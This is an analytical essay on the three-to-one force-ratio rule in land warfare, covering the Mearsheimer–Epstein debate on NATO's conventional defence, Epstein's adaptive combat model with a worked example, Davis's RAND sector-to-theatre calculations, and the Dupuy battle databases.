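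Mearsheimer then used the rule to judge whether the Pact could win quickly. A quick Soviet victory required a blitzkrieg, in which armoured forces break through the front at a few places and drive deep into the rear before the defender can recover. NATO planned to fight close to the border and had few reserves behind it, so Mearsheimer expected a breakthrough there to decide the war. By the three-to-one rule, the Pact would need at least three times NATO's strength wherever it tried to break through, and Soviet doctrine set the requirement at five times. The Pact could not reach that superiority anywhere if it attacked in many places at once, but it could by massing its forces in one or two places, as long as NATO did not reinforce them. Mearsheimer concluded that the likely result was a long war of attrition, which he thought Soviet leaders would not choose to start.

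Mearsheimer based his case on more than the three-to-one ratio. In *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, Biddle (1989) writes that Mearsheimer made the outcome depend on the relative strength of the forces, the terrain, the number of troops that fit on a given length of front, and how fast each side could reinforce the threatened sector. Mearsheimer also doubted that Soviet junior leaders had enough initiative to exploit any gap they made.

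Still, the number of divisions NATO needs depends heavily on which ratio the analyst thinks is safe. On Hamilton's figures, NATO would need 54 armoured division equivalents to keep the overall ratio down to 1.5:1, about 40 to keep it at 2:1, and 27 to keep it at 3:1. With 46, it would be eight short of the 1.5:1 standard but nineteen above the 3:1 standard. Mearsheimer wanted NATO to mobilise early enough to keep the Pact below 2:1, and did not argue that it could survive odds of 3:1 along the whole front. But Kupchan points out that Americans were debating whether to add or remove one or two division equivalents, which is much less than the differences between these standards.

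### Epstein's objections

Among other things, Epstein complained that Mearsheimer had not settled what to count. In his writing on Europe, Mearsheimer used armoured division equivalents. In 1989 he explained that these scores were appropriate there because the two sides' troops were about equally skilled, and that elsewhere the analyst had to adjust the scores for quality first. Epstein replied that Mearsheimer gave no instructions for making the adjustment. He also asked which battles counted as breakthrough battles, and whether reserves belonged in the initial force ratio. Counting reserves can change the ratio considerably. An attacker with 60,000 soldiers against 20,000 in the front line has a ratio of 3:1, but it falls to 2:1 if the defender has another 10,000 an hour away and they are counted.

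Epstein's 1988 article also listed nine breakthrough battles in which, by his count, the attacker had won with less than a 3:1 advantage. He could also point to the US Army's analysis of 598 battles from Trevor Dupuy's collection. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and the 3-1 Rule* reports that attackers in those battles won 74% of the time when they had at least three times as many men, but still won around 60% of the time with smaller advantages, and even when they were somewhat outnumbered. If 3:1 were the minimum for success, most attacks with smaller advantages should have failed.

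Epstein's remaining objection was to using any single ratio. Kupchan calls an assessment static if it predicts the result directly from the starting forces, and dynamic if it uses each day's result as the starting point for the next. The three-to-one rule is static. It leaves out a defender who falls back to save his army, an attacker who slows down because his losses are too high, and aircraft that keep destroying tanks while the ground forces manoeuvre. Epstein had built a model that included all three.

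### How the Adaptive Dynamic Model works

Epstein published the first version of his Adaptive Dynamic Model in 1985 and revised it several times. The equations here come from his 1997 book, as presented in a set of university lecture notes, *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War*. They cover only ground combat. The full model, in his 1990 book, adds reinforcements and air power.

The model runs in steps of one day. Let A(t) be the number of attackers at the start of day t and D(t) the number of defenders. Let x(t) be the fraction of the attackers lost that day and y(t) the fraction of the defenders.

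The analyst starts by choosing an exchange ratio, ρ, which fixes the defenders' losses once the attackers' are known:

defenders lost = attackers lost ÷ ρ

Each side also has a loss threshold, which is the largest fraction of its force that it is willing to lose in a day. Call these X for the attacker and Y for the defender. A defender whose losses yesterday were at or below Y stays where he is, so his withdrawal rate W(t) is zero. If they were above Y, he retreats, and the speed of the retreat depends on how far above Y they were:

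W(t) = W(t−1) + [Wmax − W(t−1)] × [y(t−1) − Y] ÷ [1 − Y]

Wmax is the defender's fastest possible rate of retreat, in kilometres a day. The fraction at the end is zero when his losses just reach the threshold, and would be one if he had lost everybody. Each day he closes that fraction of the gap between his current speed and Wmax.

The attacker adjusts too. His prosecution rate P(t) measures how hard he presses, and is the fraction of his own force that he would lose in a day if the defender stood still. He presses harder after a day on which he lost less than his threshold and eases off after a day on which he lost more:

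P(t) = P(t−1) × [1 − x(t−1)] ÷ [1 − X]

His actual losses are lower if the defender is moving away, because there is less contact between the armies:

x(t) = P(t) × [1 − W(t) ÷ Wmax]

Suppose that 500,000 attackers meet 500,000 defenders, with an exchange ratio of 1.1. Both thresholds are 0.1, the maximum withdrawal rate is 20 kilometres a day and the initial prosecution rate is 0.2. On the first day nobody retreats, so the attackers lose a fifth of their force, or 100,000 soldiers. The defenders lose 100,000 ÷ 1.1, which is about 91,000 soldiers, or 18.2% of their force. Both losses exceed the 10% that each side is willing to accept.

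Both sides therefore adapt on the second day. The defenders' losses were 8.2 percentage points above their threshold, and 0.082 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.091, so they retreat at 9.1% of their maximum speed, or 1.8 kilometres a day. The attackers' prosecution rate drops to 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.178. The retreat reduces that rate by 9.1%, so the attackers lose 16.2% of their remaining 400,000 soldiers, about 64,600. The defenders lose about 58,800.

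Carrying on in the same way gives these results:

| Day | Attackers at start | Defenders at start | Attackers lost | Defenders lost | Retreat (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 90,900 | 0 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 409,100 | 64,600 | 58,800 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 335,400 | 350,300 | 48,000 | 43,700 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 217,800 | 243,500 | 26,500 | 24,100 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 191,300 | 219,400 | 27,500 | 25,000 | 0 |
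| 10 | 123,400 | 157,600 | 15,700 | 14,300 | 0 |

On the sixth day the defenders' losses fall just below 10%, so on the seventh they stop retreating, and casualties rise on both sides. They retreat a little further on the eighth and ninth days, then stop for good about 15 kilometres behind where they started.

The retreat changes how fast the armies shrink and where the losses occur, but not who wins a fight to the finish. The attackers always lose 1.1 soldiers for each defender lost, so A − 1.1D stays at −50,000 throughout the battle. The attackers will therefore run out first, leaving about 45,000 defenders, whatever thresholds and speeds the analyst chooses. This is the same condition for winning as in Lanchester's linear law, even though Epstein subtitled his 1985 book *Dynamic Analysis without Lanchester Theory*. He did allow the exchange ratio to vary with the size of the forces, and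 if it is proportional to D ÷ A, the condition becomes very nearly that of the square law.

Kupchan, crediting Biddle with the point, writes that withdrawal can change who wins in Epstein's model only by giving air power more time to work or, if the analyst adds reinforcements, by giving them time to arrive. Mearsheimer's 1989 article made a similar criticism. The objection is weaker if victory means holding territory, because 15 kilometres may then matter a great deal. But Epstein had defined the wartime objective as wearing down the enemy's force.

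If the exchange ratio ρ is fixed, the break-even force ratio, at which both sides lose the same fraction of their forces, equals ρ. An analyst who believes in the three-to-one rule can enter ρ = 3 and get a break-even point of 3:1, while one who thinks the defence is worth much less can enter 1.1. The model can be used to work out what a belief about the defender's advantage implies over several days, but not to test whether that belief is correct.

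### Mearsheimer's defence and Dupuy's reply

Mearsheimer answered in 1989 with "Assessing the Conventional Balance: The 3:1 Rule and Its Critics". He said the rule applied to a frontal attack on prepared positions by troops about as capable as the defenders. He argued that it described what happened on average, so a few victories at lower odds did not disprove it. He also objected that Epstein had used incorrect data for his nine battles and had ignored surprise and differences in quality between the armies.

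To show this, he recalculated the force ratios with Dupuy's formula for combat power, which adjusts a force's strength for the quality of its troops and the circumstances of the battle. After the adjustment, the attacker's advantage was more than 3:1 in seven of the nine battles and close to 3:1 in the other two. Kupchan accepts that, because of this result, the nine battles do not clearly refute the rule.

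It is much weaker as evidence for the rule. All nine attacks succeeded, and victories at high odds cannot show that attackers fail at low ones. Most of the ratios would also fit a rule that attackers need 2:1. Using the formula also risks the double counting described earlier, because Dupuy's combat power already includes multipliers for defensive posture and good terrain. Kupchan notes that Mearsheimer had not used combat power for Europe but firepower scores, which leave out troop quality, tactics and terrain.

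Mearsheimer used Dupuy's formula while disputing his data. He thought the Army's collection of battles was a poor test of the rule because it mixed different kinds of fighting. Some of the engagements were not breakthrough battles, some defenders had no prepared positions, and the ratios compared only numbers of men. These are fair criticisms of how Epstein used the collection. But General DePuy's figure of 2.6 also came from Dupuy's records, so if those records are worthless, so is almost the only calculation anyone had offered for the rule.

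Dupuy replied that summer in "Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule". According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), he defended his research and pointed out errors in Mearsheimer's account of it, after which the editors of *International Security* closed the discussion. He generally thought that a simple 3:1 ratio of troops had limited use as a guide for military planners but was useless for analysis. Ten years earlier, he had asked what the ratio was supposed to count and said that neither numbers nor firepower meant much unless the circumstances were known.

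On one important point, Dupuy was closer to Mearsheimer than this exchange suggests. Both thought that an attacker with a low ratio of raw numbers could have a high ratio of effective strength. In a later book on attrition, Dupuy wrote that surprise multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5, and sometimes more, so commanders who expect to achieve it will attack with less than 3:1. An attacker with 1.5:1 and a surprise factor of two fights as if he had 3:1. Dupuy's other reason was troop quality, which he used to explain many German attacks in the Second World War and Israeli attacks in the wars with the Arab states. He and Mearsheimer disagreed about whether anything was left of the rule after all these corrections.

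### How much of the rule survives?

Epstein's battles and the Army's count contradict the rule in its most common form, that an attacker needs three times as many soldiers to have a good chance of winning, because attackers with fewer won too often. Mearsheimer's narrower version, which covers only frontal attacks on prepared positions by armies of similar quality, has not been refuted, but mainly because nobody had tested it. A proper test would need a collection of such attacks, including those that failed, to see whether the attackers' success rate rose sharply at around 3:1. Neither man had one. The qualifications also make the rule hard to disprove, because a critic who finds a victory at 2:1 has to show that the battle met all of them. If analysts judge an army's quality partly by whether it won, no battle could count against the rule.

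The complaint about units weakens Mearsheimer's use of history more than his argument about Germany. If NATO and Soviet troops were about equally skilled, an analyst could compare their division equivalents without adjusting for skill. But the scores had other faults. Early versions favoured firepower over mobility and protection, and Posen thought this so unfair to NATO that he multiplied its scores by 1.5. That correction, which another careful analyst might leave out, reduces an apparent Pact advantage of 3:1 to 2:1.

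A rule about an assault on one position does not have to describe a month of campaigning. The objection that the ratio is static therefore applies only when someone carelessly uses it to predict a war's winner by comparing the two armies on the first day. Mearsheimer did not quite do that. He argued that losses would thin the defenders' line and eventually let the attackers through, unless NATO replaced its losses from reserves or quiet sectors. That argument is dynamic, even though he made it in words instead of equations.

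Mearsheimer said that the rule holds on average, which weakens his conclusion more than he seems to have allowed for. He thought NATO had to prevent any breakthrough because it had so little behind the front. If attackers break through half the time at 3:1, and the Warsaw Pact could arrange that ratio in three places, NATO would have only a one in eight chance of holding all three, assuming the battles are independent. So even if the rule is true, it gives little assurance to a defender who must win every battle. Mearsheimer also needed to claim that the Pact could not reach 3:1 in several places and keep it, which depends on geography and on how fast NATO could react.

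### Did Epstein have better evidence?

Epstein's model is more explicit than Mearsheimer's argument because he wrote down every assumption as a number, but those numbers can still be guesses. In his survey of the debate, Biddle notes that there are no historical data for the model's withdrawal thresholds or prosecution rates, which makes the model hard to test. Epstein usually set the withdrawal threshold at a loss of 5% a day. Kupchan asked military officers about this threshold, and their answers gave him no reason to think that 5%, or any other fixed figure, would consistently make an army withdraw.

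It is unclear what the 5% is a percentage of, because most historical studies record casualties among soldiers, while the model subtracts fighting power. Kupchan gives the example of a tank that loses one of its crew of four. The tank can usually go on fighting, though perhaps not as well, so losing 25% of its crew does not reduce its fighting power by 25%.

The assumption that retreat always reduces the defender's losses is also doubtful. A defender usually loses fewer men in a prepared position than in the open, and he has to leave that position to retreat. On 11 December 1941, at Jitra in Malaya, a Punjabi detachment of the 11th Indian Division stopped a Japanese attempt to break through. It withdrew at 3 p.m., the Japanese attacked again almost at once, and by 4.30 they had routed it. In Tunisia in May 1943, the Allies caught German and Italian troops falling back towards strong natural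 barriers and forced them to surrender. Under the equations, both retreats would have reduced the defender's losses. A fixed exchange ratio makes the problem worse, because it implies that defenders retreating along a road in daylight kill as efficiently as they did from their trenches.

Epstein tested his own model by lowering the threshold from 5% to 3%. The winner did not change, but the front moved by as much as 300 kilometres. This fits the arithmetic of the example, because thresholds determine the pace and location of the fighting, while the exchange ratio and the starting forces determine who wins. West Germany was less than 300 kilometres wide in many places, so NATO could lose the country's territory and still win the war in the model.

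Small changes in the numbers that do decide the winner can also reverse the result. In an unpublished 1988 paper, Douglas Karo applied Epstein's equations to Epstein's own scenario of a Soviet invasion of Iran. Changing the size or effectiveness of the forces by around 5% gave the Soviets victory in several cases that Epstein had scored for the Americans. Nobody can estimate the exchange ratio of a future war precisely enough to distinguish 1.1 from 0.9, but in the example above the defenders win with 45,000 soldiers left at 1.1, and the attackers win with 50,000 left at 0.9.

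Kupchan shows why small errors grow. Suppose the exchange ratio is 1.4 and the attacker loses 5% a day. If 1,400 attackers face 1,000 defenders, both sides shrink at the same rate and the force ratio stays at 1.4:1. If 2,800 attackers face 1,000 defenders, the ratio rises from 2.8:1 on the first day to about 3.1:1 two days later, and it keeps rising. Even a ratio that starts slightly above or below the break-even point moves steadily away from it. Kupchan adds that Epstein's model is less unstable than many others in use at the time.

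This matters mainly because Epstein used the model to recommend force levels to within a division or two, and not only to show that withdrawal and pace are important, which Biddle regards as his real contribution to the theory. For the Persian Gulf, he concluded that five American divisions and six wings of close support aircraft would be adequate, while the Pentagon had planned for up to seven divisions and ten wings. The Congressional Budget Office (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance*, based its assessment of Europe on a dynamic model whose equations Kupchan identifies as Epstein's. Epstein (1990), in *Conventional Force Reductions*, then used his model to argue that NATO would become safer at each stage of the arms cuts under discussion, down to equal forces at half the level of the first treaty.

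Epstein's evidence was no better than Mearsheimer's, because he relied on half a dozen numbers with almost no history, while Mearsheimer relied on one whose history was doubtful. Kupchan concluded that neither method could settle how many troops NATO needed. He did not find this very alarming, because the Soviet general staff faced the same uncertainty and would probably be reluctant to start a war whose result it could not calculate.

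### Warning time, and the case for models

Eliot Cohen, a specialist in strategy, also criticised the optimists in "Toward Better Net Assessment" (1988). He questioned whether the forces in their calculations would be there when the fighting began, more than whether 3:1 was the right number. The optimists had calculated their ratios for two armies that had both mobilised in good time. Cohen argued that the Warsaw Pact might prepare an attack quietly enough for NATO governments to hesitate, and that part of the front could collapse before the reinforcements arrived.

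British archives have since provided more support for this criticism. White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, quotes Mearsheimer's view that NATO would detect a full mobilisation "almost immediately", and compares it with a 1977 British intelligence assessment that there would be perhaps a week of firm warning, and possibly only 48 hours. The British chiefs of staff thought in 1978 that mobilising their reserves would take 15 to 20 days. In 1983, Soviet air forces in East Germany had stood down from normal flying for nearly a week before Western intelligence noticed fully armed fighters on alert.

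White also disputes the layout of the defence. Mearsheimer's diagram puts four British divisions side by side in the front line. The actual plan for that 65-kilometre-wide sector had two armoured divisions forward, a third in reserve for a counterattack, and an infantry division, mostly reservists, about 100 kilometres to the rear. Counting only the two forward divisions doubles the Pact's local force ratio at the start, but this exaggerates the difference because the reserve division was there to join the battle. Ammunition is a more serious matter, because no force ratio includes it. In 1981 the chiefs of staff told the government that the British army in Germany could not sustain conventional fighting for more than four days. If they were right, it could not have fought Mearsheimer's long war of attrition.

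White's findings count against Mearsheimer's inputs but not against the three-to-one rule itself. An attacker might well need three times the strength of a prepared defender, yet still get through easily because the defender was delayed waiting for a ferry and was not in position. White's conclusion that the Warsaw Pact would have won the conventional battle simply because it could keep fighting is also a forecast about a war that never took place.

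In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) defend the kind of work that Mearsheimer and Epstein were doing. They define campaign analysis as using a model and techniques for managing uncertainty to answer a question about a military operation. They divide it into six steps, which are choosing the question, developing a scenario, building the model, assigning values to its variables, testing how much the answer changes when those values change, and presenting the results. They reject the complaint that Mearsheimer forgot about aircraft. He left them out because he thought air power would favour NATO, so including it would only have strengthened his conclusion. That simplification is legitimate as long as he was right about air power. They are more critical of how much he concluded from a single scenario.

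Their procedure can accommodate Cohen's objection fairly easily. An analyst can model the same war with three weeks of warning or two days, and with four British divisions in the line or two, and report which changes let the Pact break through. If NATO holds in every case, the exact break-even ratio hardly matters. If it holds only with long warning and a threefold defender's advantage, then the warning time and the size of that advantage are the two numbers that most need evidence.

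## If an attacker needs three to one at one point, how many does it need overall?

An attacker who needs 3:1 at one point can manage with much less across a whole front, because he can choose where to attack and gather his troops there. In a 1995 RAND study, Davis calculated that if the break-even force ratio is 3:1 in a single sector, it is typically about 1.5:1 across the whole theatre. Break-even here means that both sides lose the same fraction of their forces. In open, mobile fighting, where defenders have no special advantage, an attacker can break even while outnumbered.

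### From one sector to the whole front

Davis divides the front into sectors, each about the size a corps or division would hold, and treats the fighting in each as a separate battle. Both armies keep part of their strength in reserve. The attacker masses his troops in a few main sectors and leaves a thin screen in the others, where he makes only feints. Davis treats losses in those quiet sectors as negligible. In the main sectors, losses follow the Lanchester square law, so a 3:1 break-even ratio means that each defender kills at nine times the rate of each attacker.

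In Davis's nominal case, both sides hold a third of their troops in reserve, the attack covers a fifth of the front, and the attacker-to-defender ratio elsewhere is 0.667:1. Suppose 90,000 defenders hold ten sectors this way, with 30,000 in reserve and 6,000 in each sector. The attacker attacks two sectors, which contain 12,000 defenders. In each of the other eight, he leaves 4,000 soldiers facing 6,000, which takes 32,000 of his soldiers in all.

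To find how many attackers this requires, let F be the overall force ratio, M the ratio in the main sectors and Q the ratio in the quiet ones. Let s be the share of the defender's front-line troops who are in the main sectors. The overall ratio is an average of the two sector ratios, adjusted for reserves:

F = r × [sM + (1 − s)Q]

Here r is the fraction of defenders in the front line divided by the fraction of attackers in the front line. If both sides hold back the same share of their forces, r is 1.

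The other equation comes from the losses. If k is the defenders' kill rate divided by the attackers', the exchange ratio in the main sectors is k ÷ M, because a larger attacking force kills defenders faster. Almost all the losses happen there, so this is also the exchange ratio for the theatre. The two armies lose equal fractions when the exchange ratio equals F, which means that M must equal k ÷ F. Putting this into the first equation gives

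F² − r(1 − s)QF − rsk = 0

In the nominal case r is 1, s is 0.2, Q is 0.667 and k is 9, so

F² − 0.533F − 1.8 = 0

The positive solution is F = 1.63, so the attacker needs about 147,000 soldiers. He keeps 49,000 in reserve and 32,000 in the quiet sectors, and sends the remaining 66,000 against the 12,000 defenders in the main sectors, a local force ratio of 5.5:1. If he spread his army evenly along the front instead, he would need 3:1 everywhere, or 270,000 soldiers.

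### Equal losses are not the same as a breakthrough

The local ratio of 5.5:1 is well above three because Davis's break-even point applies to the whole theatre. For every 1,000 defenders lost, the attacker loses about 1,630 soldiers, so each side loses 1.1% of its army. Within the main sectors, however, the defenders lose 8.3% of their strength while the attackers lose 2.5%. The attacker is winning easily there, but only a larger army can sustain that exchange ratio.

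An attacker who wanted just 3:1 in the two main sectors would need 36,000 soldiers there. With the same quiet sectors and the same share in reserve, his army would total 102,000, an overall ratio of only 1.13:1. But under the square law, a fight to the finish at those odds would destroy both forces in the main sectors, so the attacker would lose 35% of his army and the defender 13%.

The 1.63:1 figure also applies only to the start of the battle. The exchange ratio shifts in the attacker's favor as the number of defenders falls, so if nobody reinforced the main sectors and the fighting there continued to the end, the attacker would lose about 10,700 soldiers while destroying 12,000 defenders. Over the whole fight, both armies would lose the same fraction of their soldiers at a ratio of about 1.34:1.

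Davis adds that "break-even" is a misleading name for the local 3:1 point. Detailed simulations at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich suggested that battles at that ratio seldom end in stalemate and that each side has a roughly even chance of winning.

### How far the number moves

Davis tried several sets of assumptions, all with the 3:1 rule in the main sectors and a third of the defenders in reserve. The last column follows from his equation.

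| Case | Attackers in reserve | Share of front attacked | Force ratio elsewhere | Overall break-even (equal fractional losses) | Force ratio in main sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1/3 | 20% | 0.67:1 | 1.6:1 | 5.5:1 |
| A cautious defender's estimate | 1/6 | 15% | 0.5:1 | 1.2:1 | 7.4:1 |
| A cautious attacker's estimate | 1/4 | 30% | 0.67:1 | 1.8:1 | 5.1:1 |
| The same, but the defender has partly anticipated the attack | 1/4 | 30% | 0.67:1 | 2.1:1 | 4.4:1 |

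Estimates of the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO in the 1980s ran from about 1.5:1 to 2.2:1, mostly inside this range. Davis thought this explained why the argument over NATO's defences had been so hard to settle. Two analysts could accept the same count of divisions and the same 3:1 rule, and still disagree about the outcome because one expected the Pact to attack on a wider front than the other did.

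The share of the front attacked affects the overall ratio most. In the nominal case, narrowing the attack from 20% of the front to 5% lowers the overall break-even ratio from 1.6:1 to about 1.1:1. The equation sets no minimum share, but Davis argued that a breakthrough on too small a part of the front would leave most of the defender's army and territory untouched, and he thought 15% a plausible minimum. Space is also a limit, because the square law requires all the attackers to be able to shoot, and eight or nine attackers for each defender may not fit.

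The equation also undervalues reserves. It treats them as idle soldiers, so in the model a side always does better by holding fewer. Davis sets a minimum because an army without reserves can collapse after one unlucky penetration of its line. The model omits this danger because it doesn't include chance.

Under the 3:1 rule, the attacker's thin screen in the quiet sectors is safe, because the defender would need 3:1 to attack there and has only 1.5:1. The attacker could in principle thin his screen to one soldier for every three defenders, which would lower the nominal result to about 1.5:1. How far he dares to go depends on the defender. Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989) point out in *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, an earlier RAND study, that a purely static defence lets an attacker strip his quiet sectors with confidence.

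### Attacking while outnumbered

In a mobile battle in open country, defenders may have no prepared positions and attackers may have surprise and momentum. Davis represents this with a local break-even ratio of 1:1, so k is 1. In his example, the attacker attacks on 30% of the front, has a ratio of 0.83:1 elsewhere, and keeps a smaller share of its force in reserve than the defender does. The two armies then lose equal fractions of their forces at an overall ratio of about 0.84:1. An attacker with 84,000 soldiers would break even against 100,000, with a ratio of about 1.2:1 in the main sectors.

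Part of this comes from the difference in reserves. If both sides held back the same share of their forces, the ratio would be about 0.91:1. Both ratios are below one because the attacker fights where he is stronger, while many of the defenders are in sectors with little fighting.

Most commanders would want to do better than break even in this sense. Davis calculates that the attacker needs about 1.3:1 overall to keep its fractional loss rate to a quarter of the defender's, and about 2:1 to keep it to a ninth. The screen is also far more vulnerable in a mobile battle, because an enemy who attacks it no longer needs 3:1. Davis therefore gives the screen more troops here than in the nominal case, and he considers the risks of such an attack considerable.

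### What reserves and warning do to the attacker's advantage

The calculation so far assumes that neither side moves troops once the battle begins. In reality the defender sends his reserves to the threatened sectors and may then move troops there from quiet ones, which is called counter-concentration. The attacker can move troops there too, but his advantage came from fighting only a small part of the enemy army, and that part grows as the defender's reinforcements arrive.

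The table shows how much this matters in the example of 90,000 defenders. It gives the overall break-even ratio at each stage if the attacker also commits his reserves and keeps two soldiers for every three in the quiet sectors, ignoring losses already suffered.

| Stage | Defenders in main sectors | Overall break-even (equal fractional losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 12,000 | 1.6:1 |
| Both sides have committed their reserves | 42,000 | 2.2:1 |
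| Half the troops in quiet sectors have moved too | 66,000 | 2.7:1 |
| Everyone is in the main sectors | 90,000 | 3.0:1 |

At the last stage, the whole war is one big local battle, so the local rule applies to it. The result therefore depends on whether the attacker can win before the defender's reinforcements arrive. Davis compares the length of the battle with the time needed to bring up reserves and to move troops between sectors. If the battle ends before the reserves arrive, the low ratio holds. If it lasts longer, the average break-even ratio over the battle rises sharply.

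The 1989 study did a similar calculation for nine sectors, roughly the layout of the NATO front, without assuming any law of losses. It assumed that the attacker makes two main thrusts and has two attackers for every three defenders in the other sectors, and that the defender keeps a third of its force in reserve and the attacker a sixth. An attacker with an overall ratio of 1.25:1 then starts with 4.7:1 in the main sectors, which falls to 1.9:1 once both sides have committed their reserves there. At 1.5:1 overall, the two figures are 6.1:1 and 2.4:1. Davis and colleagues used this to explain a military rule of thumb whose origin nobody seemed to know, that an overall ratio above 1.25:1, and certainly above 1.5:1, is dangerous for the defender. Even at equal overall strength, the attacker starts with 3.3:1 in the main sectors, but it has to break through quickly because the ratio falls to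 1.4:1 when the reserves arrive.

A defender with warning can reinforce the threatened sectors before the attack, which helps more than sending the same troops later. In Davis's 1995 table, the attacker's break-even ratio rises from 1.8:1 to 2.1:1 if the defender has already raised his strength in those sectors by half. The 1989 team found a larger effect in a computer simulation where each side had the equipment of 18 American armoured divisions. NATO spread its forces evenly, had no prepared defences and reacted slowly. Its front collapsed, and the Pact's armies crossed the Rhine in about a week. When one more division from the reserve reached the attacked sector by the first day, NATO lost ground for two weeks but held well forward.

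NATO could also survive in the simulation by fighting delaying actions back to the River Weser, which gained it a week to bring up reserves and prepare positions. After thirty days the overall ratio had fallen to about 0.76:1, because the Pact had lost more in its attacks. These runs left out aircraft, and the authors warned that delaying actions are notoriously difficult. They also found that with 27 or more divisions on each side, NATO held at the Weser or east of it even under the pessimistic assumptions. The overall ratio started at 1:1 in every case, so the density of troops along the front mattered as well as the ratio.

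### Why the same rule can hold for battalions and fail for a theatre

Comparing how long reinforcements take to arrive with how long a battle takes to decide also explains why officers use 3:1 for units of very different sizes. Suppose the rule holds for battles between battalions. When one battalion is attacked, the division commander can often send help from a neighbouring battalion before the battle is decided. The attacker then loses its concentration, most of the division joins the fight, and the division as a whole can also hold against about three times its strength.

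Moving troops between the sectors of a theatre is much slower because the distances are longer, supplies have to follow, generals disagree about whose need is greatest, and in an alliance the neighbouring troops may belong to another country. Davis thought it could easily take ten times as long as bringing up the theatre's reserves. Most of the army therefore cannot reach the battle in time, and a 3:1 ratio for the sector becomes roughly half that for the theatre.

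The relevant length of a battle includes scouting, moving and breaking contact as well as the shooting. Intense fighting may last only ten minutes, but a defender who can withdraw and fight again further back gives his reinforcements hours or days to arrive. Davis thought this control over when and where to fight was more valuable than prepared positions, and that this was why field officers were less enthusiastic than analysts about static defences. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, American commanders knew that the Iraqis had not detected their concentration of forces, and American aircraft would have made it very hard for Iraqi forces to move in response. Davis therefore judged that even a much smaller coalition army could have broken through.

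*Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem without any shooting. Two teams of robots occupy a network of locations, and each robot can move one step per turn. The defender must move first, and the attacker wins as soon as it outnumbers the defender at any location. On a one-way ring, where each robot can stay or go to the next location, the defender needs twice as many robots as the attacker, because every attacking robot threatens two locations. If the attackers can reach three locations from at least one location, the defender needs at least three times as many robots, and in one five-location example even that is too few because some of the defender's robots are two steps away.

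Those defenders have no advantage in combat. If each could hold off three attackers, the defender on the ring would need only a third as many robots, or two for every three attackers. A local rule of 3:1 would then give an overall limit of 1.5:1. The match with Davis's usual figure is a coincidence, since a network with more routes would give a different number, but both figures arise because defenders have to guard places that the attacker may never visit.

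### How much depends on the square law

Davis assumes the square law and the 3:1 rule in each sector without testing either. He chose the square law to keep the algebra simple, but calls Lanchester equations "a poor basis for describing most combat situations". He thought the 3:1 rule was roughly right under the conditions Mearsheimer set for it. Lawrence (2010), in *Comparing the RAND Version of the 3:1 Rule to Real-World Data*, compared the local rule with battle records but did not test the conversion from a local ratio to an overall one.

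Under the square law, attackers can destroy far more defenders by concentrating their forces. If 18,000 attackers meet 6,000 defenders who have nine times their kill rate, the attackers can destroy all 6,000. If the attackers split evenly between two sectors, each with 6,000 such defenders, they destroy only about 1,600 in total before they are all lost. Slavík and Švígler (2026) prove a general version of this in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*. To destroy as many enemies as possible, a commander should give each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy there, with at most one exception. They assume that the commander knows the enemy's layout and that nobody moves between battlefields once fighting starts, so their result supports the attacker's opening move in Davis's model but leaves out the defender's response.

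Under the linear law, a local 3:1 rule means that the attacker loses three soldiers for each one the defender loses, however many he sends. For the two armies to lose equal fractions, he must have three times as many soldiers overall, and concentrating them makes no difference. He could still break through with 3:1 in two sectors and 1.13:1 overall, but he would lose a much larger fraction of his army than the defender would.

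RAND's large simulations used a compromise, loosely based on historical data, in which the ratio of fractional loss rates varies with the force ratio to the power 1.6 instead of 2. With that exponent, Davis's nominal case gives about 1.9:1 instead of 1.6:1. Hartley's exponents, fitted to several hundred battles, would put the figure above 3:1 because they imply that a larger attacking force loses more soldiers for each defender it kills. But those exponents compare different battles, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one commander moves troops from a quiet sector to a main one. Records of whole campaigns, with the strength of both armies in every sector, would be a better test of the conversion than any of these formulas.

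## How often do attackers win at each force ratio?

In the largest modern collection of battle records, attackers with three times the defender's numbers won about 70% of the time, and outnumbered attackers won about 40% of the time. The collection grew out of records of about 600 battles that Trevor Dupuy's company, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, compiled for the US Army in the early 1980s. The records list who attacked, each side's troop numbers and losses, and who won.

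### Who counted the battles, and what counts as a win

The company and the Army disagreed about the details, and each computerized its own version. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The History of the DuWar Data Bases* (2023), Christopher Lawrence and a colleague, Susan Rich, checked the company's version against the paper originals in the mid-1990s. Lawrence then divided it by size, because a day's fighting between two divisions differs greatly from six months at Verdun. One database now holds 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, most of which lasted a day. Another holds engagements between forces of roughly division size, typically 10,000 to 20,000 people fighting for a day. The institute had expanded it to 752 engagements by 2004.

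Most of the engagements in the division-level database are from the Second World War. The Dupuy Institute's *The Division Level Engagement Data Base (DLEDB)* (2019) lists 657 from that war, including 192 from Kursk and 141 from Italy. Those two campaigns make up 44% of the whole database. It also has 25 engagements from the First World War, 51 from the Arab-Israeli wars and 15 from the 1991 Gulf War, but none from Korea or Vietnam.

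Dupuy's researchers used their judgement to decide the outcome of each battle. According to the Army Concepts Analysis Agency's *Database of Battles* (1991), they named the victor in some battles because the result was clear-cut and in others because one side had accomplished its mission. Draws count against the attacker in the institute's tables. For example, the attackers advanced at Bazentin Ridge on the Somme, but the coders called the battle a draw, so it lowers the attackers' win rate.

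The troop numbers are also uncertain. The Army agency hired other historians to research 61 battles again, and their figures differed substantially from the originals in virtually every case. It had picked those battles because their figures looked odd, so the figures for the other battles may be more accurate. Lawrence reviewed a separate exercise in which outside historians commented on 16 engagements, and concluded that their suggested changes would have improved a quarter of the entries and made half of them worse. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked for Dupuy's company. The Army released its version to the public, but the institute keeps its databases private, so outsiders cannot check how it coded each engagement.

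### Division-level engagements, 1904 to 1991

The Dupuy Institute tested the Army's rule against the division-level database. It calculated how often attackers won in engagements with a known force ratio and outcome, then repeated the count without limited actions and limited attacks.

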